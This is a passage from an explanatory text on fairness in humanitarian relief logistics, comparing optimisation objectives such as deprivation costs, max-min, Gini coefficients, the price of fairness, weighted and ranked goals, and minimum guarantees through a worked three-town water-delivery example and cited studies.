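Defenders of pricing can reply that an agency with limited money has to weigh suffering against expense whether or not it writes down a price. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras argue that models without a common scale depend on weights that reflect the modeller's own preferences. Other people can at least question a stated price. This reply is persuasive if the agency publishes the price and explains where it came from, but a price hidden in the software would be no easier to challenge than an arbitrary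 weight.

Diehlmann and colleagues raise the opposite objection. After a disaster, deprivation costs can become so large that logistics costs hardly affect the plan. They consider this a mistake in many cases, because money saved on transport could buy more goods or pay for other help. Agencies also have to pay logistics costs from their budgets, but not deprivation costs. They therefore prefer to put both costs on a common scale and let decision-makers set the weight of each.

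Researchers can also measure suffering without using money. Diehlmann and colleagues describe deprivation level functions, which rate suffering from 0 to 10. This avoids asking people to name a price and reduces the effect of income. But adding the rating to a fuel bill in an optimisation model still requires a dollar value for each point. Moreno and colleagues avoid setting this value in one version of their model by minimising deprivation cost before considering logistics cost.

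Even a planner who ignored fuel would have to trade one person's suffering against another's. If the exponential formula is applied to water, one person's five-day wait, long enough to be fatal, costs the same as one-day waits for about 650 people. Minimising the total cost would mean letting that person die to spare 700 others a day without water. Gutjahr and Fischer (2018), cited by Diehlmann and colleagues, found that minimising deprivation costs on a fixed budget can produce inequitable plans, and suggest adding a term similar to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

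## Measuring fairness between places

A modeller who wants to add a fairness term to an objective, as Gutjahr and Fischer suggest, must first decide what a fair division is. *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics* (Alem, Caunhye and Moreno, 2021) finds no consensus on how to express equity mathematically in humanitarian logistics. The modeller must choose what to compare between places, such as fill rates or waiting times, and which function turns the comparison into a single score, and either choice can change which town gets water.

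### Three standards

Let xᵢ be the amount that place i receives, dᵢ its need, and fᵢ = xᵢ/dᵢ its fill rate. The utilitarian standard is the greatest total benefit, which relief models often count in goods delivered:

maximise Σᵢ xᵢ

Mostajabdaveh and colleagues warn that in a shortage this approach often favours some parts of the population and grossly discriminates against others. Minimising total deprivation cost is also utilitarian, but it counts suffering rather than goods, so a load is worth more where people have waited longer.

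The max-min rule looks only at the worst-served place and makes its outcome as good as possible:

maximise minᵢ fᵢ

A linear programme cannot contain a minimum directly, so modellers add a variable z, require xᵢ ≥ z × dᵢ for every place, and maximise z. Alem and colleagues call this approach Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, and describe it as one of the oldest and most popular ways to model fairness.

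Under the third standard, shares in proportion to need, every place has the same fill rate:

fᵢ = fⱼ for every pair of places

Anaya-Arenas and colleagues define equity this way. The modeller must also maximise the total delivered, since delivering nothing is perfectly equal.

Max-min and proportional shares often lead to the same plan, but they differ when one place cannot receive more. If a damaged bridge in the three-town example let only 10 loads through to C, strict proportionality would limit A and B to 10 loads each. The max-min rule would allow them more, since limiting them would not help C. The rule usually includes a tie-break that improves the second-worst place next, then the third, which would give A and B 45 loads each and C 10.

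None of the three formulas accounts for how badly a place was damaged. A fill rate of 44 per cent counts the same in a town with working wells as in one without, so these formulas fit IOM's reading of impartiality (aid in proportion to need) better than UNHCR's (the most urgent cases first). A modeller could follow UNHCR's reading by comparing waiting times or deprivation costs instead of fill rates.

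### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures inequality over all places together. For fill rates, with each place weighted by its need, the formula is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢ dⱼ |fᵢ − fⱼ| ÷ (2D²F)

D is total need and F is coverage. If everyone needs the same amount, the measure is the average gap between the fill rates of two people picked at random, divided by twice the overall average. It is 0 when every place has the same fill rate and approaches 1 when a tiny share of the people receive everything.

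The weights matter when places differ in size. Mostajabdaveh and colleagues give the example of three shelters with 10, 100 and 1,000 people. Two meet half their need and the third meets 40 per cent. An unweighted comparison gives the same result whichever shelter falls behind, but the weighted formula shows less inequality when the shelter with 10 people does.

### The three towns under each rule

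In the three-town example, the depot has 100 loads and 480 truck-hours. Each town needs 60 loads, and round trips to them take 2, 4 and 12 hours. The max-min plan divides deliveries equally. Sending one load to every town takes 18 truck-hours, so each town gets 480 ÷ 18, or 26.7 loads. Every town has a fill rate of 44 per cent, but 20 loads stay in the depot because the trucks have no hours left.

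A planner can instead insist on delivering all 100 loads and apply the max-min rule only to plans that do so. The towns then get 53.3, 23.3 and 23.3 loads. The table compares these plans with three others.

| Rule | A | B | C | Delivered | Lowest fill rate | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least truck time, all 100 delivered | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0.40 |
| Lowest Gini, all 100 delivered | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 33% | 0.13 |
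| Proportional fairness | 43.4 | 35.7 | 20.9 | 100 | 35% | 0.15 |
| Max-min, all 100 delivered | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 100 | 39% | 0.20 |
| Max-min | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 80 | 44% | 0 |

Two of the plans that deliver everything rank differently under the Gini coefficient and the max-min rule. Compared with sending 40, 40 and 20 loads to A, B and C, the max-min plan gives C another 3.3 loads, which takes 33 extra truck-hours. The only way to free those hours without delivering less is to move 16.7 loads from B to A, where each trip is 2 hours shorter. B loses far more than C gains, and A, which suffered least, gains the most. The Gini coefficient rises because it also reflects the wider gap between A and B.

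Proportional fairness belongs to a family of rules that runs from the utilitarian standard to max-min:

maximise Σᵢ fᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α)

At α = 0 the formula is the sum of the fill rates. A higher α gives more weight to gains in poorly served places. At α = 1 it becomes the sum of their logarithms, which is called proportional fairness, although it does not divide goods in proportion to need. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches max-min, as *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) explains. A planner can choose a compromise but has to justify the value of α.

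### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced a standard way to measure what a fair rule costs:

price of fairness = (S − T) ÷ S

S is the greatest total benefit any plan can achieve, and T is the total under the fair plan. In the three-town example, with benefit counted in loads, S is 100 and T is 80, so the price of max-min fairness is 20 per cent. If the planner puts delivering all 100 loads ahead of fairness, the price is zero, but the lowest fill rate falls from 44 to 39 per cent.

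Mostajabdaveh and colleagues use the same name for the percentage increase in unmet need. The max-min plan raises unmet need from 80 loads to 100, so the figure by their definition is 25 per cent. Readers comparing figures from different papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

Bertsimas and colleagues also worked out how high the price can go. If n places could each achieve the same outcome when they had all the resources to themselves, the price of max-min fairness is at most:

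1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)²

The limit is 25 per cent for three places, 67 per cent for ten and 96 per cent for a hundred.

An extreme case shows where the limit for three places comes from. One town lies next to the depot and takes almost no truck time, while each of two remote towns would need all the truck time to be fully supplied. The plan with the greatest total fully supplies the near town and one remote town. The max-min plan gives all three about half of what they need. Even the near town gets only about half, because the few minutes of truck time saved there slightly raise deliveries to the other two. The total delivered falls from the full need of two towns to that of one and a half, a loss of 25 per cent.

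The three-town example doesn't meet the condition for this limit, because trucks serving only one town could bring 60 loads to A or B but only 40 to C. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) derives an exact limit for such unequal cases. It also shows that, with many claimants, the worst possible loss is smaller than the earlier general bounds implied.

These limits describe the worst case. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* cites a result in which, under restrictive assumptions, a max-min allocation comes close to the greatest possible total as the problem grows. However, models with random utilities may not represent disaster relief well, because a broken road makes the same town hard to reach for every truck.

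The price of fairness alone cannot show whether a fair plan is worthwhile. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), by the same three researchers, describes the notion of the right objective as "fairly nebulous". A loss of 20 loads may be acceptable if the town that would have received them already had water, but not if its people were also going thirsty.

### Fairness from one day to the next

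Places can get equal shares each day and still receive almost nothing on some days. Anaya-Arenas and colleagues therefore distinguish equity, which compares places within a period, from stability, which compares one period with the next.

In one of their test cases, six distribution points needed supplies over eight periods. Incoming stock covered all the need in the first two periods, then 70, 50 and 90 per cent, and more than enough after that. The researchers tried three objectives:

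- With a penalty on total unmet need, one point went entirely without supplies in one period.
- With a penalty on the largest gap between points, all the points shared each shortage about equally, but unmet need reached 60 per cent.
- With a penalty that rose steeply as a point's unmet share grew, no point ever lacked as much as 20 per cent of its need.

The steep penalty worked so well because the solver held back some stock in the first two periods for the coming shortage. It had exact information about when that shortage would start and end. An agency without this information could keep water in the depot for a shortage that never happens, while people go without it.

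### Fairness models for Rio de Janeiro state

Alem and colleagues applied the Gini coefficient to a mountainous region of Rio de Janeiro state where floods and landslides are common. They used a model to decide where to open relief depots and how much of six kinds of aid to store, and then to plan deliveries to 13 municipalities. They built 18 equally likely disaster scenarios from records for 2000 to 2018, and set budgets that could meet only about 30 per cent of need.

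The study compared four objectives. The first maximised coverage alone. The second subtracted from coverage a penalty based on the Gini mean difference, a popular shortcut that compares places in pairs. The third, the full Gini model, maximised coverage × (1 − G), with G computed from the Lorenz curve, which orders places from least to most supplied and plots their cumulative share. This computation is slow because the order of the places depends on the plan, so the fourth, a clustered version, grouped similar municipalities first.

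The researchers kept the depots and stocks from each model unchanged and tested them on 100 new sets of needs, drawing each municipality's need at random between its lowest and highest recorded levels.

| Objective | Average Gini | Change in coverage | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.80 | – | 4 seconds |
| Mean-difference formula | 0.66 | +3.8% | 16 seconds |
| Clustered Gini | about 0.45 | −2.7% | 41 seconds |
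| Full Gini | 0.39 | −26.3% | 1 hour (time limit) |

The coverage-only model opened two depots and the clustered model opened five, which suggests that spreading stock across more depots helps reduce inequality. The mean-difference model achieved slightly higher coverage than the coverage-only model. This is possible because each model optimised its depots for the 18 historical scenarios, and the test used different scenarios.

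The clustered version appears to offer the best trade-off, since it cuts the average Gini coefficient by about 45 per cent for a small loss of coverage. The loss may be small partly because, in five of the 18 scenarios, this version puts all the affected municipalities in a single group, so its Gini coefficient is automatically zero and only coverage counts. The paper's text also overstates the clustered model's advantage over the mean-difference formula. It reports a 41.65 per cent improvement in equity, but the results table gives that figure for the full model and 31.99 per cent for the clustered one.

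### Comparing quantities instead of fill rates

A more serious problem is that the Gini coefficient in this study compares how much each municipality receives as a share of the whole region's need, not how much of its own need is met. If two towns need 90 and 10 loads and both receive everything they need, the coefficient is still 0.4. It would be zero if each town received 10 loads, even though the larger one would then have only 11 per cent of what it needs.

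This also affects which plan the model selects. Dividing 50 loads at equal fill rates would give the large town 45 and the small one 5, for a coverage × (1 − G) of 0.30. Sending 40 and 10 instead raises it to 0.35, so the optimiser meets all of the small town's need but only 44 per cent of the large town's.

The mean-difference formula weights each place by its need, so any plan with equal fill rates gets a perfect score. But Alem and colleagues graded all four models with their own coefficient. By that measure, equal fill rates would look unfair just because some municipalities have far more victims than others. For example, Petrópolis had 152,277 victims in 2013, while Macuco never had more than 1,000 in any recorded year.

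The paper's records allow an estimate of the size of this effect. If every municipality needed half its highest recorded level, the midpoint of the range in the tests, a plan with identical fill rates everywhere would have a Gini coefficient of 0.63. The mean-difference model averaged 0.66, only slightly higher. This removes the main reason for thinking its plans were less fair to people in need, though it doesn't prove they were fair, because very different plans can have the same coefficient. Alem and colleagues claim only that such plans are less equitable from the perspective of the original Gini coefficient. The comparison shows that the mean-difference model divided quantities less equally, but determining whether it was less fair to people in need would require the fill rate of each municipality under each plan.

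The coverage-only model's average of 0.80 is well above 0.63, which suggests that its deliveries were more concentrated than the need and that smaller municipalities lost out. The full Gini model, at 0.39, probably spread deliveries too evenly. To spread quantities more evenly than the need, it has to give small municipalities higher fill rates than large ones on the whole.

The paper's original scenarios also fit this pattern: municipalities had 32 per cent of their need met on average under the coverage-only model and 56 per cent under the full Gini model. This average gives Macuco the same weight as Petrópolis, so it can rise even when fewer people get help.

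Caunhye and Alem, who wrote that paper with a third researcher, used the mean-difference formula themselves the same year. Their *Practicable Robust Stochastic Optimization under Divergence Measures* (2021) combines it with a term that gives priority to more vulnerable areas, again for disasters in Brazil.

### The 34 per cent reduction in inequality

Mostajabdaveh and colleagues compare fill rates weighted by the number of people, so their study avoids this problem. Their model plans truck routes and deliveries from one depot to a group of shelters when there isn't enough for everyone. Alongside travel time, it minimises a combined measure of unmet need and inequality:

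I = μ + λΔ

Here μ is the average unmet share of need, Δ is the average gap between two people's unmet shares, and λ sets how much inequality matters. The researchers chose λ = 0.5, the highest value at which taking supplies from someone without benefiting anyone else can never improve the score.

At this value, μ is 1 − F and Δ is 2FG, so the formula becomes 1 − F(1 − G), and minimising it is the same as maximising coverage × (1 − G). Alem and colleagues maximise the same combination, and the two studies differ mainly in whether G compares fill rates or quantities. In the three-town example, the measure is 0.67 for the cost-only plan, 0.56 for both max-min plans and 0.52, the lowest possible, for the plan that sends 40, 40 and 20 loads.

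The figure of 34 per cent comes from tests in which travel time was not a tight limit. Plans that minimised the combined measure had a Gini index of inequality in unmet need 33.68 per cent lower on average than plans that minimised only unmet need, with no increase in total unmet need. This was possible because many plans tie on total unmet need, as in the three-town example, and minimising the combined measure selects a fairer one.

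The study also tested plans that minimised inequality alone. These were perfectly equal but left 50 per cent more need unmet on average. That figure may exaggerate how much equality increases unmet need. An objective that measures only inequality scores all perfectly equal plans the same, however much they deliver, so the solver was not set up to find the one that delivered the most.

The effect of fairness on coverage depended on the limit on total travel time. In one case from the Kartal district of Istanbul, accounting for fairness did not reduce coverage when the limit was either generous or very tight. At three intermediate limits, using the combined measure raised unmet need by 4 to 15 per cent. Mostajabdaveh and colleagues conclude that a planner with a moderately tight limit has to weigh coverage against fairness to avoid seriously unfair plans.

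Koç University's press release *New Algorithm Helps Deliver Disaster Aid Faster and More Fairly* (2026) reports a reduction in inequality of up to 34 per cent "without compromising delivery speed". In the paper, 34 per cent is the average reduction, and the amount of unmet need, rather than delivery speed, stayed the same. Across 20 test cases, the plans with the best combined score took 1.2 to 3.8 times as much total travel time as the shortest plans. The solver was not set to minimise travel time in that calculation, so these ratios overstate the necessary delay, but they don't support a claim that fairness leaves speed unchanged.

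### When one place can absorb everything

The main objection to the max-min rule is that a single place that is nearly impossible to reach can use up almost all the resources. If landslides closed the road to C, the agency might have to hire a helicopter, which would cost the equivalent of 90 truck-hours per load. One load for each town would then cost 96 truck-hours, and the same budget of 480 would supply only five loads each. C would use 94 per cent of the budget, and 85 loads would stay in the depot. Without C, the other two towns could have 50 loads each, so including C takes 90 loads from them to give C five. As the cost of reaching C rises further, the number of loads each town receives falls towards zero.

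Other rules limit what C can claim without leaving it out.

| Rule | A | B | C | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Equal share of what each town could get alone | 34.3 | 34.3 | 3.0 | 71.6 |
| Deliver all 100, then max-min | 60 | 37.7 | 2.3 | 100 |
| Deliver all 100, then lowest Gini | 49.0 | 49.0 | 2.1 | 100 |
| Max-min between A and B only | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the second rule in bargaining theory. It compares each town's deliveries with the most that town could get from the whole budget, which is 60 loads for A or B but only 5.3 for C. This stops C from absorbing everything, but it does so by giving C a smaller claim because its road is bad, which conflicts with a strict reading of impartiality.

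The two rules that first require full delivery rank the goals strictly. *Distributional Robustness and Inequity Mitigation in Disaster Preparedness of Humanitarian Operations* also uses ranked goals, in a model of relief stockpiles that considers shortages and equity. In the helicopter example, with ranking, C gets about half of what it would under max-min, and the depot can send out 85 more loads. But C still meets only 4 per cent of its need, so if its people have no other source of water, many could die under any of these plans.

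A defender of max-min can reply that the objection counts every load as equally valuable. Five loads could keep some people in C alive, while many of the loads that A and B lose might only make life more comfortable there. This reply works only if A and B have other water. If they don't, cutting each from 50 loads to 5 also puts lives at risk, but a rule that compares only fill rates produces the same allocation in both cases.

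The objection also depends on C staying isolated. In the original example, equal shares leave 20 loads in the depot because a round trip to C takes 12 hours. If engineers repaired enough of the road to cut the trip to 8.4 hours, the same trucks could deliver 33.3 loads to every town and empty the depot, and the price of fairness would fall to zero.

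## Combining goals by weights, ranking and minimum guarantees

A relief planner usually has several goals, such as delivering a large total, dividing it fairly and keeping transport costs low. Gutjahr and Nolz write in *Multicriteria optimization in humanitarian aid* that methods for handling many goals are an especially fast-growing part of research on disaster logistics. Modellers can weight the goals and add them up, rank them, turn some of them into constraints, or compute a range of plans and let people choose. Each method requires someone to judge how much one goal matters compared with another, but the harm from a poor judgement differs between methods.

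### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each goal by a weight and adds the results. It assumes a fixed rate of exchange between goals, so a large enough gain in one can always make up for a loss in another. The weights also depend on the units. If one goal is truck time saved, switching from hours to minutes makes it count 60 times as much unless the modeller also changes its weight.

In the three-town example, a planner who wants to favour C could count each load delivered there w times:

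maximise a + b + wc

subject to

a + b + c ≤ 100

2a + 4b + 12c ≤ 480

0 ≤ a, b, c ≤ 60

| Weight w | A | B | C | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
| Between 3 and 6 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Above 6 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

(Below 1, some other ways of splitting the 100 loads between A and B score the same.)

Once w passes 1, switching a load from B to C raises the score, and the solver keeps switching until it has used all the truck hours, at which point C has 25 loads. Another trip to C takes as long as three trips to B, so it raises the score only if w is above 3. Once no trips to B remain, another trip to C replaces six trips to A and raises the score only if w is above 6.

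Small changes in w near these thresholds can cut off a town's supplies. Raising w from 2.9 to 3.1 takes B's last 15 loads and gives C only 5 more. Raising it from 5.9 to 6.1 takes all 60 loads from A and gives C another 10, but raising it from 3.5 to 5.5 changes nothing. Two experienced people could easily disagree by 0.2 about how much more a load is worth in C, and they couldn't tell from the weight alone that the disagreement mattered.

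The jumps occur because a linear programme's solver searches for a best plan at the corners of the permitted region. The plan that sends 40, 40 and 20 loads lies on an edge between two corners, so no set of weights makes it the only best plan. An objective that gives less credit for each additional load to the same town, such as proportional fairness, avoids the jumps.

Weights that look sensible can also favour the wrong town. A planner might give loads to A, B and C weights of 1, 2 and 3 to match the damage. The highest-scoring plan then sends them 24, 60 and 16 loads respectively, which leaves C with the lowest fill rate, at 27 per cent. A load to C has three times the weight of a load to A, but the trip takes six times as long, so an hour of driving to C adds only a quarter of a point to the score, compared with half a point for A or B.

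### Ranked goals

With ranked goals, the solver first finds the best value of the most important goal. It then optimises the next goal among only the plans that achieve that value, and so on down the list. The planner doesn't have to choose weights, but the method assumes that no improvement in a lower goal can justify even the smallest loss in a higher one.

The order in which goals are ranked can greatly change the plan. If the total delivered comes first and deliveries to C come second, towns A, B and C get 60, 15 and 25 loads. In the opposite order, C gets 40 loads and the others get none, so A and B lose 75 loads between them while C gains 15. A weight on C between 1 and 3 produces the first plan and a weight above 6 produces the second, so ranking C first has the same effect here as giving it a very large weight.

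Lower-ranked goals affect the plan only when several plans tie on the higher ones. Many plans deliver all 100 loads, so the next goal can affect which of them is chosen. Only one plan delivers 40 loads to C, so any goal ranked below that has no effect.

Planners can soften a ranking by allowing the top goal to fall short of its best value. If deliveries to C may fall 10 per cent below the maximum, C gets 36 loads and A gets 24. If they may fall 25 per cent below it, C gets 30 loads and A gets 60. Somebody still has to choose this tolerance, but here a small change in it changes the plan only slightly.

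### Minimum guarantees

A minimum guarantee is a constraint that protects a goal without giving it a weight or a rank. Any plan that leaves a town's fill rate below the stated level is unacceptable, whatever it achieves elsewhere. Once the town reaches that level, the guarantee does not entitle it to more supplies.

An optimiser that only minimises delivery costs will therefore tend to give places that are expensive to reach no more than the minimum. If the depot must deliver all 100 loads in as few truck-hours as possible, and every town must get at least 30 per cent of its need, the plan sends 60 loads to A, 22 to B and 18 to C. C receives exactly its minimum, although 56 truck-hours remain unused.

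Raising the guarantee to 50 per cent would give each town 30 loads. The depot has enough water, but the deliveries would take 540 truck-hours and only 480 are available. The solver would return no plan because the problem is infeasible. The staff may have set the guarantee when the road was better. Today the trucks can support an equal fill rate of at most 44 per cent. That limit would fall to 40 per cent if the round trip to C grew from 12 hours to 14.

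Commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi can help find conflicting constraints, or look for a plan that violates them as little as possible. Staff first have to specify which constraints the plan may violate and how to measure the violation. The table shows four possible instructions.

| Instruction to the solver | A | B | C | Truck-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use as few extra truck-hours as possible | 30 | 30 | 30 | 540 |
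| Make the total shortfall below 30 loads as small as possible | 30 | 30 | 25 | 480 |
| Make the largest shortfall as small as possible | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 480 |
| Break as few guarantees as possible | 0 | 30 | 30 | 480 |

The extra 60 hours would require five more trucks. If the agency can't find them, minimising the total shortfall puts all of it on C, the town that most needed the guarantee, even though the rule seems neutral. Cancelling one load to C frees 12 hours, so cutting deliveries there is the quickest way to make the plan feasible.

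An instruction to break as few guarantees as possible gives even less predictable results. The plan in the last row breaks only A's guarantee, but it leaves A with nothing. Cutting B to 15 loads or C to 25 would also break just one guarantee, so all three plans satisfy the instruction equally well.

Modellers sometimes avoid infeasibility by adding a penalty for each load that a delivery plan falls short of the guarantee. The program will then always return a plan, but the guarantee becomes another term in a weighted sum. If the penalty is too low, the solver will break the guarantee even when the trucks could meet it.

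### Choosing from a Pareto frontier

A modeller can also postpone the judgement until people have seen the trade-offs. To trace the Pareto frontier between deliveries to C and total deliveries, the modeller fixes the number of loads for C, maximises the total, and repeats the calculation with other numbers of loads for C.

| Loads to C | Total delivered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100 |
| 28 | 94 |
| 30 | 90 |
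| 35 | 65 |
| 40 | 40 |

Each extra load to C lowers the total by 2 between 25 and 30 loads, and by 5 above 30. A manager can see from this that 30 is a natural point to reconsider, which would not be obvious from a weight of 3 or 6. The frontier also includes the plan with 28 loads for C, which is not the unique best plan for any weight w.

Choosing from the frontier still implies a weight. A manager who picks 30 loads is acting as if a load to C were worth between 3 and 6 loads elsewhere. The advantage is that the manager can see the result before accepting it.

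This becomes harder with more goals. With four goals, a modeller who tries ten levels for each of three and optimises the fourth has to solve 1,000 problems. Few people could compare so many plans in the first days of a disaster, so somebody has to prepare a shortlist, and a plan left off it can't be chosen. A plan can also be on the frontier and still be unacceptable. If saving truck time is one of the goals, delivering nothing is on the frontier, because no other plan saves as many hours.

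*Reallocating and Sharing Health Equipments in Sanitary Emergency Situations* (2020), a model for sharing equipment in Spain during the COVID-19 pandemic, lets decision-makers choose whichever of four objective functions they prefer. One also evens out unmet demand over time, so that a small shortage one week does not come at the expense of a severe shortage in another. Giving them this choice respects their judgement, but a formula is harder to choose than a plan because its consequences appear only after the solver has run.

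### Measuring what relief experts prefer

Gralla (2012), in *Human and Modeling Approaches for Humanitarian Transportation Planning*, reports that the weights and penalties in earlier relief models were based on assumptions rather than evidence, with the deprivation cost of water as an important exception. Gralla surveyed experienced logisticians to try to measure these values, and the work was published as a journal article (Gralla, Goentzel and Fine, 2014).

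Gralla first watched ten expert teams plan deliveries in a simulated emergency and noted how they judged their own plans. Gralla drew five measures from these observations: the total delivered, the priority given to certain goods, the priority given to certain places, speed and cost. The survey then used conjoint analysis, a technique from market research. Respondents chose between complete plans that differed in several features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature contributed to their choices.

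The survey scenario was the first week after a major earthquake in a cold, mountainous region. Eighteen respondents trained others in emergency logistics and had 11.7 years' experience on average, mainly at large international agencies. Another 12 were studying for a master's degree in humanitarian logistics and had worked in the field for 8.3 years on average, some of them at small agencies. The table shows how much each feature influenced their choices.

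| Feature | Range tested | Trainers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requested cargo delivered | 40% to 80% | 33% | 24% |
| Priority between types of goods | strict ranking to even mix | 21% | 18% |
| Priority between places | strict ranking to even mix | 17% | 21% |
| Speed | most in days 1–3 to most in days 4–7 | 18% | 15% |
| Cost of the week | $0.5 million to $3.5 million | 10% | 21% |

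Cost mattered least to the trainers. Some explained that donors would pay whatever was necessary after a major emergency. Students from smaller agencies considered $3.5 million an extraordinary sum for a week's transport.

This difference is large enough to reverse a decision, so an agency that wanted to use expert weights would have to decide which experts to use. For example, one plan might deliver 80 per cent of the cargo for $3.5 million, and another 60 per cent for $2 million. On the trainers' average scores, the extra cargo adds 53 points and the extra cost takes away 31, so the more expensive plan is better. On the students' scores, the extra cargo adds only 10 points and the extra cost takes away 75, so the cheaper plan is better.

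Both groups preferred a compromise between strict ranking and equal treatment. They wanted to send 70 per cent of the cargo to high-priority locations and 30 per cent to the others, because they thought a little aid could do much more good in a lower-priority community than none. For goods, they pointed out that someone with shelter but no sanitation may be safe from the cold and still fall ill. These answers are direct evidence that the logisticians surveyed did not want urgent places ranked strictly ahead of the rest.

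Survey respondents were told to treat every combination of features as possible, but real road networks rule some combinations out. If C were the only high-priority town in the three-town example, sending 70 per cent of the water there would limit total deliveries to about 53 loads. Respondents might have wanted a different mix if they had known about such limits.

The students' results are also less reliable. When the survey repeated a question that was in effect a choice between two plans, 89 per cent of trainers gave the same answer but only 50 per cent of students did, which is the rate expected from random answers. The weights hold only for the ranges used in the survey, since a wider range of costs would have made cost appear more important.

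Gralla deliberately asked experts instead of recipients, arguing that recipients' preferences differ between emergencies, are almost impossible to collect during one, and may overlook benefits such as the role of sanitation in preventing disease. Gralla accepts that experts have other concerns, including the need to raise money from donors. Health economists face a similar choice between quality-adjusted life years, which draw on the preferences of individuals or communities, and disability-adjusted life years, which draw on those of health experts.

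Another method is to infer weights from an organisation's past actions. *Elicitation of Preference among Multiple Criteria in Food Distribution by Food Banks* describes an algorithm that uses a food bank's actions in a single period to estimate the weight the food bank gives to equity, effectiveness and efficiency. The researchers worked with a food bank in North Carolina. Its staff did not have to answer questions, so the method suits charities with no time to work regularly with modellers. But broken trucks and closed roads also affect deliveries, so the estimated weights could reflect past limitations rather than preferences.

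When one plan is better than another on every goal, planners can choose it without deciding which goal matters more. *A fuzzy multi-objective programming model for the delivery and distribution* applies four goals (prioritisation, effectiveness, efficiency and equity) to the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, and uses AI to adjust the model's parameters automatically. It reports a remarkable improvement in the four goals compared with uncoordinated relief. Once the waste is gone and any further gain for one goal means a loss for another, planners do have to decide which goal matters more.

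### Moral and contextual rules

Gralla's study of the ten teams found that people were good at working out the goals, but their habit of building a plan one step at a time was a possible weakness. Optimisation models produced better plans in the thesis's tests, though models of human methods could do nearly as well if they applied the right rules consistently. A solver is therefore most useful after somebody has defined the goals, including moral rules, which are some of the hardest to define.

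Such rules can conflict when a modeller turns them into formulas. Suppose A and B are in government territory and C is in rebel territory. The modeller translates neutrality into a constraint that both sides must receive the same amount, and then maximises the total. The best plan sends about 34 loads to A, 34 to C and none to B. This violates impartiality, because the government side has twice the need but gets no more water, and B gets nothing despite being more badly damaged than A. OCHA's definition of neutrality only forbids taking sides, so the modeller could drop the constraint, but the rebels might then see most of the trucks going to their enemy and close the road to C.

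Access to a disaster zone often depends on negotiation. A commander might open a road for two days on condition that nearby villages also receive water. Staff can enter the time limit and the villages' share into the solver as constraints, but they must judge for themselves whether accepting the condition would compromise the agency's independence and whether the commander will keep his word.

Host communities raise a similar problem. If C is a camp for displaced people, residents of the surrounding villages may be poor too, and they will see the trucks drive past. They could turn against the camp if they get none of the water, but any water they get is taken from people in greater need. Planners could guarantee the villages a minimum amount, but the right amount depends on local relationships that can change within a week.

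Looting is easier to include, because planners can estimate how often convoys come under attack. Newman (2026) compares probabilistic modelling with robust optimisation for relief supply chains that face natural and human disruption. Even a good estimate of the risk would leave open the moral question of whether to accept an armed escort from one side, which may get the water through but later make the agency look partisan.

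Other circumstances are missing because nobody thought of them. The National's opinion article *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) describes an elderly Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh who could not update his biometric record. An automated system cut off his aid, and he had no way to reach anyone who could correct the decision. A rule requiring up-to-date records may have seemed reasonable to the people who wrote it. They could add an exception for him, but the next case may involve something else they did not foresee.

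Who may set the rules is also disputed. Rodríguez-Espíndola, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Humanitarian logistics optimization models*, examine how far decision-makers have been involved in such models and how to get more of the models used. Involving decision-makers would not by itself give aid recipients a say. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that genuine consultation lets people disagree, challenge an institution's categories and demand accountability. It adds that technical safeguards reduce particular risks but do not establish who has authority.

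### Whether to encode these choices at all

The article in The National argues that an algorithm cannot make such choices fairly. Agencies define even "life-saving" in incompatible ways, depending on whom they serve and how, and the article argues that choosing between these definitions is a moral act that cannot be coded. Software would favour whatever is easy to count. A system trained on past aid would also give forgotten crises low priority because people had neglected them before. Finally, an algorithm does not feel the weight of denying someone aid, as a person does.

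These objections are not equally strong. The risk of copying past neglect is practical, and it applies equally to weights inferred from old deliveries. People disagree over what counts as life-saving, so no formula is neutral, but a solver can apply whichever definition they choose. The article offers no evidence that people who feel the burden of deciding divide aid more fairly, and it concedes that aid workers already use severity scores and spreadsheets to turn suffering into numbers.

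The main reply is that leaving a moral rule out of the program also sets a priority, just as an objective that counts only cost in effect gives no weight to how long people wait. Agencies without software face the same problem, since a shortage forces them to leave somebody out. According to the article, the UN is now prioritising 88 million of an estimated 500 million people in dire need.

This reply is strongest when a program's plan takes effect unless somebody stops it. It is weaker when staff decide each case, because they can consider facts that no rule mentions and change their decisions when those facts change. But staff at two depots may treat similar towns differently, and people in the town that loses out may never learn why.

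An agency can also encode only the requirements that people agree on. It might forbid any plan that gives a town nothing and let its staff decide every other trade-off. In the three-town example, that rule would exclude the cost-only plan of 60, 40 and 0 loads, but a solver still minimising truck time would then return 60, 39 and 1.

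## Need data and what the optimiser cannot see

A minimum guarantee, or any other rule based on fill rates, works only if the agency knows how much each place needs. *A lexicographic maximin approach to the selective assessment routing problem* (Hakimifar, Hemmelmayr and Tricoire, 2022) cites a 2012 review which found that most studies of relief distribution assume that needs are known or can be estimated.

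### A fair plan built on a wrong number

In the three-town example, A, B and C each need 60 loads of water. Suppose the earthquake cut C's telephone lines, and the only message that got out was one neighbourhood's request for 10 loads. The agency enters needs of 60, 60 and 10, and sets the solver to give every town the same fill rate, as high as possible.

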